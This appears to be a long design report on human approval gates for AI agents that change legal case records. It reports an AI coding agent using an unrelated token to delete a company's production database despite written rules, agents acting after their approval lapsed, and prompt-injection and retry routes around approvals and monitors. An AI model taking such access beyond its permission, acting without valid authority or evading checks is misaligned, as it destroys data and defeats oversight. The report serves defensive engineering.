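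Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what changed. A second language model reads the report and decides whether to keep the result or restore the copy. In a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary-looking tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Showing the approving model the actual effects of a command reduced both harm and wrongful blocking, whereas showing it predicted effects reduced only harm.

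Caper's approver is a model and its tasks are programming tasks, so these figures don't show how much a lawyer would benefit. The method could still help with legal calendars. Suppose a firm's software calculates 14 other deadlines from the trial date. The agent's tool call contains one new date, but approving it would move 15 entries. Running the call on a copy of the calendar first would show all 15, including any that a lawyer had set by hand. This wouldn't work for an email or a court filing, because there is no copy of the outside world to test it on. For those, the review screen has to list the recipients and attachments instead.

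A full record of the effects would be too long to read. Caper cuts its reports to about 1% of the size of the raw record and includes a count of the events left out. A review screen for legal case records could similarly show the entries relevant to the change, a count of the rest, and a link to the full record.

### Tracing each value to its source

Some legal software already puts the evidence beside the proposal. When a lawyer uploads a court notice or order, Clio's software turns the dates into draft calendar events and tasks with the source text next to each one, according to *Legal AI software that works across your clients, matters, and firm*. The firm's staff check the drafts before they go on the calendar. Clio's *What is Manage AI and How to Access it* describes the source text as a way for the user to verify the information before saving.

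This is an improvement on a bare date. If the order sets a hearing for 3 June and the draft event shows 6 March, the reviewer can see that the software swapped the day and the month. These descriptions are Clio's own and include no figures on how often the dates are right or how often users catch the wrong ones.

Clio also keeps an event log that records the time, the user for whom the AI acted and a description of the event. Administrators can review 90 days of activity. A dispute about a missed deadline may start much later, so a firm should save the source passage with the calendar entry.

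*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applies a stricter rule to customer-service agents. A second language model, PolicyGuide, follows the conversation and gives the agent the next step that the company's policy requires. Before authorising a write action, PolicyGuide must record each argument's value and its source, which is either "user message" or the tool result and record that supplied the value.

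The agent can take a customer's word for a preference, such as which seat to book, but it must look up any fact that the company's records hold, such as whether the customer bought insurance. Another instruction forbids the agent to carry a value from one record into another.

The same rule would help with the false letter about the 14 June deadline. The screen would give the source as "letter from opposing counsel", so a reviewer could see that no court order supports the date. A firm could also make the gate reject any court deadline that lacks a court source.

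Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, with nearly all of the improvement in telecom and airline tasks. When simulated customers tried to talk the airline agent into forbidden changes, they succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20% without PolicyGuide. These results cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the source rule contributed. No human reviewers took part in the tests.

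In a measurement more directly relevant to review, Kang and colleagues counted how often the agent made a change without first doing a lookup the policy required, in tasks that ended correctly. In airline tasks, the agent skipped the lookup for 25.4% of changes without PolicyGuide and 15.6% with it. In retail tasks, the figures were 47.6% and 34.7%.

An agent can reach the right answer without checking, and the proposal will look the same as one that it checked carefully. The review screen should therefore list the agent's lookups, taken from the system's log. A list written by a language model may include a check that never happened.

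PolicyGuide's own source records have this weakness, because a model writes them. Ordinary software can fix part of the problem by searching the named document for the quoted passage and flagging any quotation it can't find. PolicyGuide's source rule is worth copying into a legal gate, but its way of blocking changes is not, because it intercepts the first unauthorised change and then lets an immediate second attempt through. In stress tests, all 13 forced retries succeeded.

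### A correct quotation and a wrong deadline

A perfect source record can still support a wrong date. In this invented example, a judge issues an order on 2 March 2026 requiring the defendant to answer the complaint by 23 March. On 11 March, the judge extends the deadline to 30 March. A lawyer then asks the agent to put the answer deadline on the calendar.

1. The agent searches the matter file and finds the order of 2 March.
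2. It proposes a calendar entry for 23 March and attaches the sentence that sets the date.
3. The reviewer compares the entry with the sentence. The case number, the party and the date all match.
4. The reviewer approves, and the calendar now shows a deadline that the court has replaced.

The agent quoted a genuine order accurately, and its proposal would satisfy PolicyGuide's rule that every value must come from a record. Checking the source passage more carefully would only make the reviewer more confident in the proposal. A second approver who saw the same screen would probably approve it too.

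One more line would reveal the error: "11 March 2026: order extending time to answer to 30 March". The reviewer only needs to see that the court acted on the same deadline after the date of the source, even if they don't know that the agent missed this order.

The harm depends on which side the firm represents. The defendant's lawyers would lose a week of preparation. The plaintiff's lawyers might ask the court on 24 March to declare the defendant in default, six days before the answer was due. If the second order had shortened the time instead, the defendant's lawyers could miss the deadline.

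An agent could easily overlook the second order, because a judge may issue an order as a line of text on the docket, with no PDF attached, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *What is an “Endorsed Order”?* explains. The parties still get an electronic notice. Under the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Rule 5005-11 Court-Issued Documents*, such text-only orders are "official and binding". An agent that searches only a folder of PDFs will miss them, and so will a tool that extracts dates only from uploaded documents.

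### Why court notices are not enough

Having the agent read every notice the court emails may not solve this. AT&T's lawyers relied on such notices in a patent case and lost the right to appeal (O'Malley, 2015, *Two-Way Media LLC v. AT&T, Inc*, U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit).

On 22 November 2013, a trial judge denied four motions in which AT&T challenged a jury's verdict. Three of the motions were confidential. In its notices, the court labelled the orders on those three as granting permission to file under seal, without mentioning that they also denied the motions. The court corrected the docket three days later but sent no new notices. AT&T's lawyers discovered the denials on 15 January 2014, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

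The mislabeled notices had gone to 18 lawyers at two firms, and assistants had downloaded the orders. The trial judge refused to extend the time to appeal, holding that lawyers must read the orders themselves. The appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one and also held that AT&T should have checked the docket. The judgment was worth $40 million with interest, according to the ABA Journal's *Oops! Mislabeled docket notices don't excuse blown deadline in $40M appeal*.

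An AI agent that read only the notices would have made the same mistake, though no agent was involved in this case. It could have reported three sealing orders and supported each one with an accurate quotation. A review screen should therefore link to the order itself and take its list of later entries from the court's docket. If the AT&T lawyers had looked at a current docket on any day after 25 November, they would have seen the corrected descriptions.

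The case also shows the danger of filtering the list too tightly. Software that displayed only entries containing words such as "deadline" or "extend" would have hidden the three mislabelled orders. A safer screen would put likely matches at the top and leave the others visible underneath. In a case with hundreds of later entries, it could list the judge's orders first, since these are the most likely to change a date.

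PACER charges fees for looking up a federal docket, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a missed deadline. The firm could also save a copy of the docket each morning and use it all day, as long as the screen shows when the copy was saved and the reviewer can refresh it.

### Showing what the agent could not check

When reviewers see "no later entries," they need to know whether the software searched the docket and found nothing, or whether the login failed, the copy was a week old or the agent's account couldn't see sealed entries. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* usefully labels evidence as current, stale, missing or altered for privacy.

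For the answer deadline, the screen might state that the software last read the docket on 9 March. The reviewer would then know that the 2 March order was the latest as of that date, and that nobody had checked since. That isn't enough to approve the deadline on 12 March, because the extension came on 11 March. The gate could disable the approval button for court deadlines until someone refreshes the docket. Tasks that don't depend on the docket, such as a reminder to buy printer paper, should not have to wait for that.

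The instructions for Caper's approver include a similar warning not to treat the absence of an observed problem as proof of safety. People need the same reminder, especially on a screen where every other field matches. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* makes the related point that matching fields must not look like proof that the action is right.

The screen should also explain what each button does. If the reviewer refuses the 23 March entry, the calendar may be left with no answer deadline, which could be worse than an early one. It would be better to correct the date in the proposal to 30 March. The software should then replace the source passage with the order of 11 March. Otherwise, the next person who checks the calendar will find 30 March beside a sentence that sets 23 March and may change the date back.

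## How is an approval tied to the change that takes effect?

A record can end up wrong even after a reviewer has carefully checked and approved the proposal. The agent might send different values after the approval, or a colleague might change the case while the proposal is waiting. To prevent both, the gate has to store the exact change, attach the approval to it and check the case again when it commits the change.

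Direct studies of this mechanism in legal work are lacking, so the evidence comes from security research on general-purpose agents, technical documentation for legal and other software, and an accident at a company that makes software for car rental businesses.

### From proposal to commit

Suppose a court's agent reads a judge's order and proposes to move a hearing from 3 June to 10 June. A gate could handle the proposal in eight steps.

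1. The gate copies the tool call, with every argument, into storage that the agent can't edit.
2. It records the version of the case that the agent read, in this example version 41.
3. It builds the review screen from the stored values, not from the agent's description of them.
4. The reviewer signs in personally, and the gate confirms that this person may approve this kind of change.
5. The gate attaches the decision to the stored values by computing a *digest*, a short code that comes out differently if any of the values change.
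6. Immediately before the commit, it checks that the case is still at version 41.
7. It makes the change once and marks the approval as used.
8. It logs the result, even if the commit failed.

In step 2, the connector should note the version each time the agent reads something. Otherwise, if the agent reads the case at 08:50, a clerk changes it at 08:55, and the gate looks up the version at 09:00, the gate will treat the agent's old information as current.

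Step 5 matters because approving a tool is different from approving one use of it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates this with a user, Alice, who wants an agent to send a reply. If she approves the sending tool, the approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. A prompt injection can use that approval to send out private data, and Alice's own reply then fails because the approval has been used up. If she approves the exact reply, the software will send only that text. A button labelled "Allow calendar changes" has the same problem as approving the sending tool.

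*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command in a different folder. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant fact had changed. The vendors have fixed all 17 faults. The sample can't show how common such faults are, because it includes only those that vendors found and published.

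Agents that work through web pages need another comparison, because a page can alter a form after the person clicks "approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes software that records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If they differ, the software cancels the action and requests approval again. On a court's e-filing site, the values to compare would include the case number, the filing party and the document.

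### The clerk's entry at 09:20

The version check in step 6 protects against changes made by other people. In this invented example, everyone does their job correctly:

- **09:00** The agent proposes moving the hearing to 10 June, based on version 41 of the case.
- **09:10** A reviewer opens the proposal and starts checking it against the judge's order.
- **09:20** Another clerk enters a newer order that moves the hearing to 17 June. The case is now at version 42.
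- **09:30** The reviewer approves 10 June. The gate finds version 42 instead of 41, leaves the record alone and returns the proposal for review, with the 09:20 entry at the top.

Without the check, 10 June would replace 17 June without an error message. Programmers call this a lost update. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), a web standard that has since been replaced, defines conditional requests that prevent it.

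The gate must not transfer the approval to version 42, because the reviewer has never seen that version. It could warn the reviewer at 09:20 that the case has changed, which would save ten minutes of work. It would still need the final check, since an entry can arrive a second before the reviewer clicks to approve.

The commit step looks like this in pseudocode:

```
commit(proposal_id):
    begin transaction
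        p = load_and_lock(proposal_id)
        lock(p.case)
        a = p.approval

        if p.status != "approved" or now > a.expires:
            result = "refused: no live approval"
        else if a.digest != digest(p.tool, p.arguments, p.case, p.version):
            result = "refused: values differ from those approved"
        else if current_version(p.case) != p.version:
            p.status = "needs review"
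            result = "refused: case has changed"
        else:
            apply(p.tool, p.arguments)
            p.status = "committed"
            result = "committed"

        write_log(p, a, result)
    end transaction
```

A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. The lock prevents anyone else from changing the case between the version check and the write. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the extra checks added an average of less than a millisecond to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds, which is too short a delay for a reviewer to notice.

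The digest includes the version because an approval and its version have to stay together. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still live. If software checks separately whether there is a live approval and whether an approval names version 8, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8.

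### A version of what?

Some legal software already has version checks. According to Clio's *ETags*, each record in Clio has a code that identifies its current version. An application can send the code with an update, and Clio refuses the update if the record has changed since the application read it. The application then has to fetch the new version and look for conflicts.

Clio doesn't require the code, though, so a connector that leaves it out can overwrite a colleague's work. GIG Cymru's *Concurrency control*, a technical standard from the Welsh health service, requires the server to refuse any update sent without a version. A law firm can't impose that rule on Clio, but it can make its own gate send the code every time.

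Clio's check covers updates to existing records, but a new calendar entry has no earlier version to compare, and new deadlines are among the riskiest things an agent adds. In the earlier example of the 23 March answer deadline, the docket had changed but the calendar hadn't. The gate therefore needs to store the version of everything the proposal relies on, as well as that of the record the proposal would change.

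Using one version number for the whole case would catch more conflicts but also cause many false alarms. If a colleague adds a note about parking at the courthouse, the number goes up and a correct deadline goes back for review. In a busy case, some proposals might never take effect. A reasonable compromise is to send a deadline back for review if the deadline itself, the court's orders or the list of parties has changed, and to ignore changes to notes and tasks.

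A firm can't lock the court's docket while it updates its own calendar. It can check the docket just before committing the change, which shortens the gap in which a new order could be missed from hours to seconds. To cover that gap, the firm should recheck the deadlines already on its calendar whenever a new order arrives.

The firm's approval gate and its matter system often come from different companies, so they can't share a transaction. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permission that names the exact change and soon expires. The approval service issues the permission, and the system that holds the record marks it as used in the same operation that writes the change. If the reviewer withdraws the approval, the permission can still work until it expires, so it should last only seconds or minutes.

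If the connection drops just after the gate sends a change, the gate can't determine whether the change took effect, and sending it again might create two hearings or email a client twice. For an update to an existing Clio record, the version check also prevents duplicates, because a retry after a successful update would carry an old code. For any other change, the gate should check the record for the change before retrying, and log the outcome as unknown until it is established.

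### Agents often miss the change

A simpler method is to tell the agent to check that its approval is still valid. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on simulated business services, instructing them to make a change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of those conditions changed partway through without notice to the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of those runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30.

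That is partly unfair to the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change. In the other 14, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine. When the service sent a notice, the totals fell to one for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Notices are worth sending, but two weaker models often went ahead even with them. Services that checked authority at the moment of the write let no unauthorised change through, as their design guarantees.

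Another experiment found a smaller benefit from improving the agent and its tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a test on 66 tasks in which researchers rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and combined separate tools into one. The share of runs with this kind of flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

### How PocketOS lost its database

An approval step controls only the changes that pass through it. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, found another route.

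The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also had permission to delete the live database. The agent deleted it with a single request, which took nine seconds.

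Railway's system didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that people who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway had built this safeguard only for the website, which people normally used. The agent used the programming interface, where the same deletion took effect immediately.

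The deletion also removed the backups, and the newest one Crane could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, his customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups.

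Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which one to pick. By Railway's account, the token was valid and the system accepted it as designed, so stronger passwords would not have helped. A legal commentary on Mondaq nevertheless calls the deletion command "unauthenticated".

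PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against unrequested destructive actions. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice and the token system and programming interface have to enforce the limits.

### Who should hold the keys

In a law firm, the agent's account should only be able to read the matter and add proposals to the gate's queue. Only the gate's account should be able to write to the record, and only through the commit step. The reviewer's account should be able to approve a proposal but not alter its stored values. If the agent can also use a browser that is already logged in, or an administrator's token from a settings file, it can change the record without any approval, perhaps while trying to be helpful.

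The connector's access token is safer on a separate server that runs the gate than on the user's computer. One connector for Clio encrypts its token and saves it on the user's computer, according to Socket, a software security company. Encryption protects the token if someone copies the file, but it may not help if the agent can run programs on that computer under the same user's account, because the connector has to be able to decrypt the token there.

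Some confirmation steps depend on which program the user is working in. Relativity's *Anthropic Claude* documents a connector that can ask for confirmation before it creates, edits or deletes anything on the company's evidence platform. As of 30 June 2026, the confirmation request appeared in Claude Code, which is made for programmers. In Claude.ai and Claude Cowork, which lawyers are more likely to use, the tools ran immediately without confirmation. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes the same behaviour in a general database connector.

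A legal connector could instead refuse to write when it can't put such questions to the user. Under the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, a program must declare whether it can do this, and the connector can check first. Even then, the question can't replace a gate, because whoever is using the agent answers it, and that person may have no authority to approve the change.

### What a reviewer can do besides approve

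Approval prompts are already common in other fields. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products, mostly for programmers and businesses, and found that 15 ask people to approve actions as the agent works. Some prompts offer only "allow" and "deny". LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action, and the coding agent Devin accepts written comments on its plans.

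A gate for case records needs five responses:

| Response | What the gate does next |
|---|---|
| Approve | Rechecks the version and commits the stored values |
| Edit | Saves a new proposal in the editor's name and cancels the old one |
| Reject | Closes the proposal and shows the reason to the next reviewer if the agent tries again |
| Ask | Keeps the proposal pending until someone adds the missing evidence |
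| Escalate | Sends the decision to a named person with more authority |

Editing a proposal has to create a new one because earlier approvals were for the old values. If two lawyers must approve a limitation date and the second corrects it, the first has approved only the old date and needs to review the new one. When only one approval is needed, the person who edits the date can also approve it, just as they could have entered it themselves.

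The most common extra option in the survey is "always allow", which turns off approval requests for a type of action. Wang and colleagues note that each click permanently widens what the agent can do without approval, and they found only two products that support narrowing it again. A legal gate should leave this option out. The person responsible for the firm's list of reviewed actions should decide whether deadline changes still need approval, rather than a paralegal with 30 proposals waiting.

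### When nobody answers

A proposal should expire if nobody decides on it. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, blocks the action and logs the event when the time runs out. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, has sample code that waits seven days for an answer on an expense claim. Another sample sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24.

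Those times are far too long for a recalled warrant, and blocking the action isn't safe either, because the old warrant stays active. A court should set a time limit for each type of change based on the harm a delay could cause, and the system should alert a person when a proposal expires. Before the usual reviewer goes on leave, the court also needs to give a deputy permission to approve changes. In Cloudflare's sample, the escalation step only prints a message about the manager, so a court that copied it would still have to build the rest.

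The approval needs a shorter limit. A commit normally follows within seconds, so an approval still unused after ten minutes suggests something has gone wrong. If the case system goes down overnight, someone should review the proposal again in the morning before the gate commits it.

### When one approval can cover several changes

Reviewing related changes as a group can be quicker and safer, because the reviewer sees how they fit together. The survey found research systems that group related actions into one decision or ask for approval of a whole plan. Railway's website collects changes into a list that shows what each one would do, and the user can remove individual items before applying the rest.

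Several changes can share an approval if the reviewer can check them all against one source. For example, if a presiding judge signs an order that moves 40 listed cases to another courtroom, a reviewer can compare the order's list with the agent's and approve all 40 changes together. But if the agent took 40 new hearing dates from 40 different orders, the reviewer has to open every order, and a single "approve all" button would make it easy to approve them all after opening only two or three.

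The reviewer must also be able to see each item, and the gate has to store a digest of each one. Approving a plan such as "update the deadlines after the new trial date" doesn't meet these requirements, because the agent hasn't calculated the dates yet. The reviewer can correct a bad plan at this stage, but still has to approve the dates once the agent has calculated them.

Version checks can wrongly reject changes in a batch. If 15 deadline changes are all based on version 41 of a case, committing the first creates version 42, and the gate then rejects the other 14. The gate should check the version once and make all 15 changes in one transaction.

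When changes depend on each other, one failure should cancel the whole batch. If the new trial date went through but the deadline for expert reports stayed where it was, the calendar would be inconsistent. The 40 courtroom changes are independent, so if three of those cases have changed since the agent read them, the gate can commit the other 37 and return the three, as long as the reviewer gets a list of them.

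Rolling back a database can't recall a sent email, so if a batch includes both calendar changes and notices to the parties, the gate should finish the calendar changes first and send the notices only if those changes succeed. If the fourth of six notices then fails, the agent shouldn't restart the batch, because the first three recipients would get a second copy. The gate should retry only the notices confirmed unsent.

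### What the log should record

A November 2026 opinion piece in Legal Reader proposes that law firms require an "action receipt" for everything an agent does to a matter or sends outside the firm. The systems that accept the action would produce the receipt, so it wouldn't depend only on the agent's account. In a hypothetical example, an agent's chat history shows its work as complete, but a notification the agent queued earlier goes out afterwards with the wrong client's file.

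The table shows what a receipt might contain for the hearing proposal. Most of the fields come from Legal Reader. The case version and the copy of the review screen are worth adding because without them nobody could later explain why a careful reviewer approved the 10 June date.

| Field | Entry for the 09:30 attempt |
|---|---|
| Case and record | Case number, hearing entry |
| Who gave the instruction | Clerk who started the agent |
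| Agent and tools | Agent's own account, model, connector version |
| What the agent read | Judge's order, with a digest of the file; case at version 41 |
| Proposed change | Hearing date from 3 June to 10 June |
| Agent's permission | Propose hearing changes, until 17:00 |
| Reviewer | Name, role and login used |
| Review screen | Saved copy, opened at 09:10 |
| Decision | Approved at 09:30, with the reviewer's reason |
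| Result | Refused, case at version 42 |
| Cancelled jobs | Notice of the new date to the parties |

The last row covers an agent's queued jobs, which may still run after a court withdraws the agent's permission. Legal Reader suggests testing this by giving an agent several harmless tasks, withdrawing its permission and then trying to run each task. The article reports no test results, and the receipt remains a proposal.

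The log needs separate entries for the decision and the result. Cloudflare's sample code writes "approved" to its log before the approved work runs, so the log alone can't show whether the change took effect. The sample keeps this log in an ordinary database table with nothing to stop someone from editing it later, although the guide calls it immutable. In another sample, the approve button always sends the name "admin", so a firm that copied it would have a log that lists the same reviewer for every approval. The approval gate should take the reviewer's name from the login session.

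### A click is not a review

Even if it recorded the right name, Cloudflare's sample log would show only who made the decision, when, and any reason they gave. It doesn't record what was on the screen. If a lawyer were accused of approving a wrong deadline, neither the lawyer nor the firm could use the log to show whether the later order was visible.

A saved copy of the screen proves what the reviewer could see. The log can also record whether they opened the source document and how long they kept it open. These details are better evidence that a reviewer didn't read the document than that they did. A reviewer who approves a change three seconds after opening a 12-page order hasn't read it, but one who takes five minutes may have been doing something else. In the AT&T case, assistants downloaded the orders that started the appeal period, but the lawyers still missed the deadline.

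The reviewer's own work is stronger evidence. If they correct a date, ask for a missing page or write "page 2 of the order, no later order on the docket at 09:29", they have probably looked at the source. Writing the note takes about a minute, which is reasonable for a limitation date but excessive for a client's new phone number. The note should be in the reviewer's own words, because adding a ready-made sentence from the software takes only another click.

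A log this detailed will contain privileged and sealed material, including the lawyer's instructions to the agent. The firm should give the log the same access limits as the matter, including ethical walls. It could also store a digest of each document and a link to it instead of a second copy. The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log or delete from it.

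## Why do reviewers approve errors?

Reviewers approve errors because they get too many requests, lack the information to judge them, trust the agent too much, or are short of time or unwilling to contradict someone senior. These causes need different remedies. For example, a reviewer might approve an answer deadline of 23 March after the judge has extended it to 30 March. If this is their sixtieth proposal of the day, sending them fewer might help. If the screen doesn't show the order extending the deadline, they could make the same mistake on their first proposal of the day.

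Most of the evidence comes from programmers, from doctors, and from volunteers supervising simulated errands. The legal evidence is limited to a law firm's apology for a flawed court filing and an argument about AI-drafted rulings in Los Angeles. Neither involves an agent with write access to a case record.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask users for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the company's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests.

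A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most of an agent's proposals may be sound. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer who approves 99% of the sound proposals and 10% of the wrong ones approves 97.2% overall. A careless reviewer who approves 99% of the sound proposals and 90% of the wrong ones approves 98.8% overall. The careless reviewer lets through nine times as many errors, but the overall approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points.

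Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of the individual prompts, and concluded that people look harder at plans. They may, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and a programmer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

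The only way to tell careful approval from careless approval is to know which proposals were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't be the whole explanation, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A firm that shortened its reviewers' queues and changed nothing else might see only a small improvement.

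The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a lawyer who approves a bad filing may face sanctions. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic alternative the default. The 13.6% figure is better read as a warning about routine approval than as an estimate for law firms.

Even so, it shows how much the catch rate matters in the earlier cost formula. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors instead of 70%, an error has to cost about $735, rather than about $143, for a review to break even. Reviewing a deadline change would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent an average loss of $54. But $346 of the $400 expected loss would remain, and the firm might believe it had dealt with the problem.

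### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. As Anthropic first described it, the process has four steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse.
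2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the same evidence before making a final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection.

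On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 real actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, which would have brought back many of the interruptions.

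In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A similar error in legal work would be to treat a lawyer's request to "tidy up the Smith calendar" as consent to delete a hearing, when the lawyer had agreed to some changes but not that one.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers, far more than the testers did. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a substantially higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, particularly because file edits bypassed the check.

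A classifier like this could stop an agent from emailing a matter file to an unknown address. It would be much less useful for catching a wrong hearing date, because it has no access to the judge's order to check the date against. Exempting edits inside the project folder is also riskier in a law firm, where a calendar entry may be restored too late.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small law firm that relies on Claude's prompts to trigger human review should therefore check which mode its sessions start in. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions still start in manual mode by default at organisations that use its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Other organisations can choose the same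 default.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

Even an attentive reviewer sometimes can't tell whether to approve a change. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead them to do so. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. A few reports involved both.

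In most of these cases, then, there was no prompt to misread. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to turn prompting off. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this, since 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The 290 reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely write public reports about sessions that went well. Weaknesses in the software around the AI model contributed to 218 of the reports, more than user review did, and the model's own mistakes contributed to 168.

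One uninformative prompt in the study was a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run. Similarly, a paralegal can't tell from the prompt "share the Smith folder with J. Patel" whether Patel is the client's barrister or the opponent's expert witness.

The same difficulty arose in a browser game about approving agents' commands. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed one in three threats over 40,000 plays, but acknowledges that several prompts were ambiguous. One command involved a settings file that is fairly harmless on some computers but contains secret keys on others, and players couldn't know which kind of computer it was.

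The players nevertheless caught about two-thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the commands were different and the players had chosen to take part. But the players were presumably looking for threats, and the testers were trying to finish a coding task. A reviewer who treats approval as a step toward finishing other work is in the testers' position.

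Better screens can help when reviewers lack information, but even with the best screen, the volunteers who reviewed office tasks approved 24% of the bad proposals. People evidently also approve errors when the evidence is in front of them.

### Trusting a process that looks reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a better display can worsen automation bias, or too much trust in the machine.

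In one study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers that Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, had given to research questions. Each person judged four answers using an ordinary log of the agent's steps and four using a new display. Two answers in each set of four were wrong. The new display listed the requirements of the task, marked the ones the agent had apparently met, stated the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence.

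When participants spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log. The averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so accuracy was higher only because they rejected fewer correct ones. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.64 with the log.

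The marks may have added to the false confidence. They came from the agent's own record of its work, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed that requirement as met. Some participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. The sample was small, and the true rise in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

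This result doesn't necessarily contradict the volunteer experiment, because the best screen there gave no verdict and its description of the result was always correct. A legal review screen that puts a green tick beside "deadline verified" would be more like the display that raised false confidence, unless the tick came from a check the agent didn't control.

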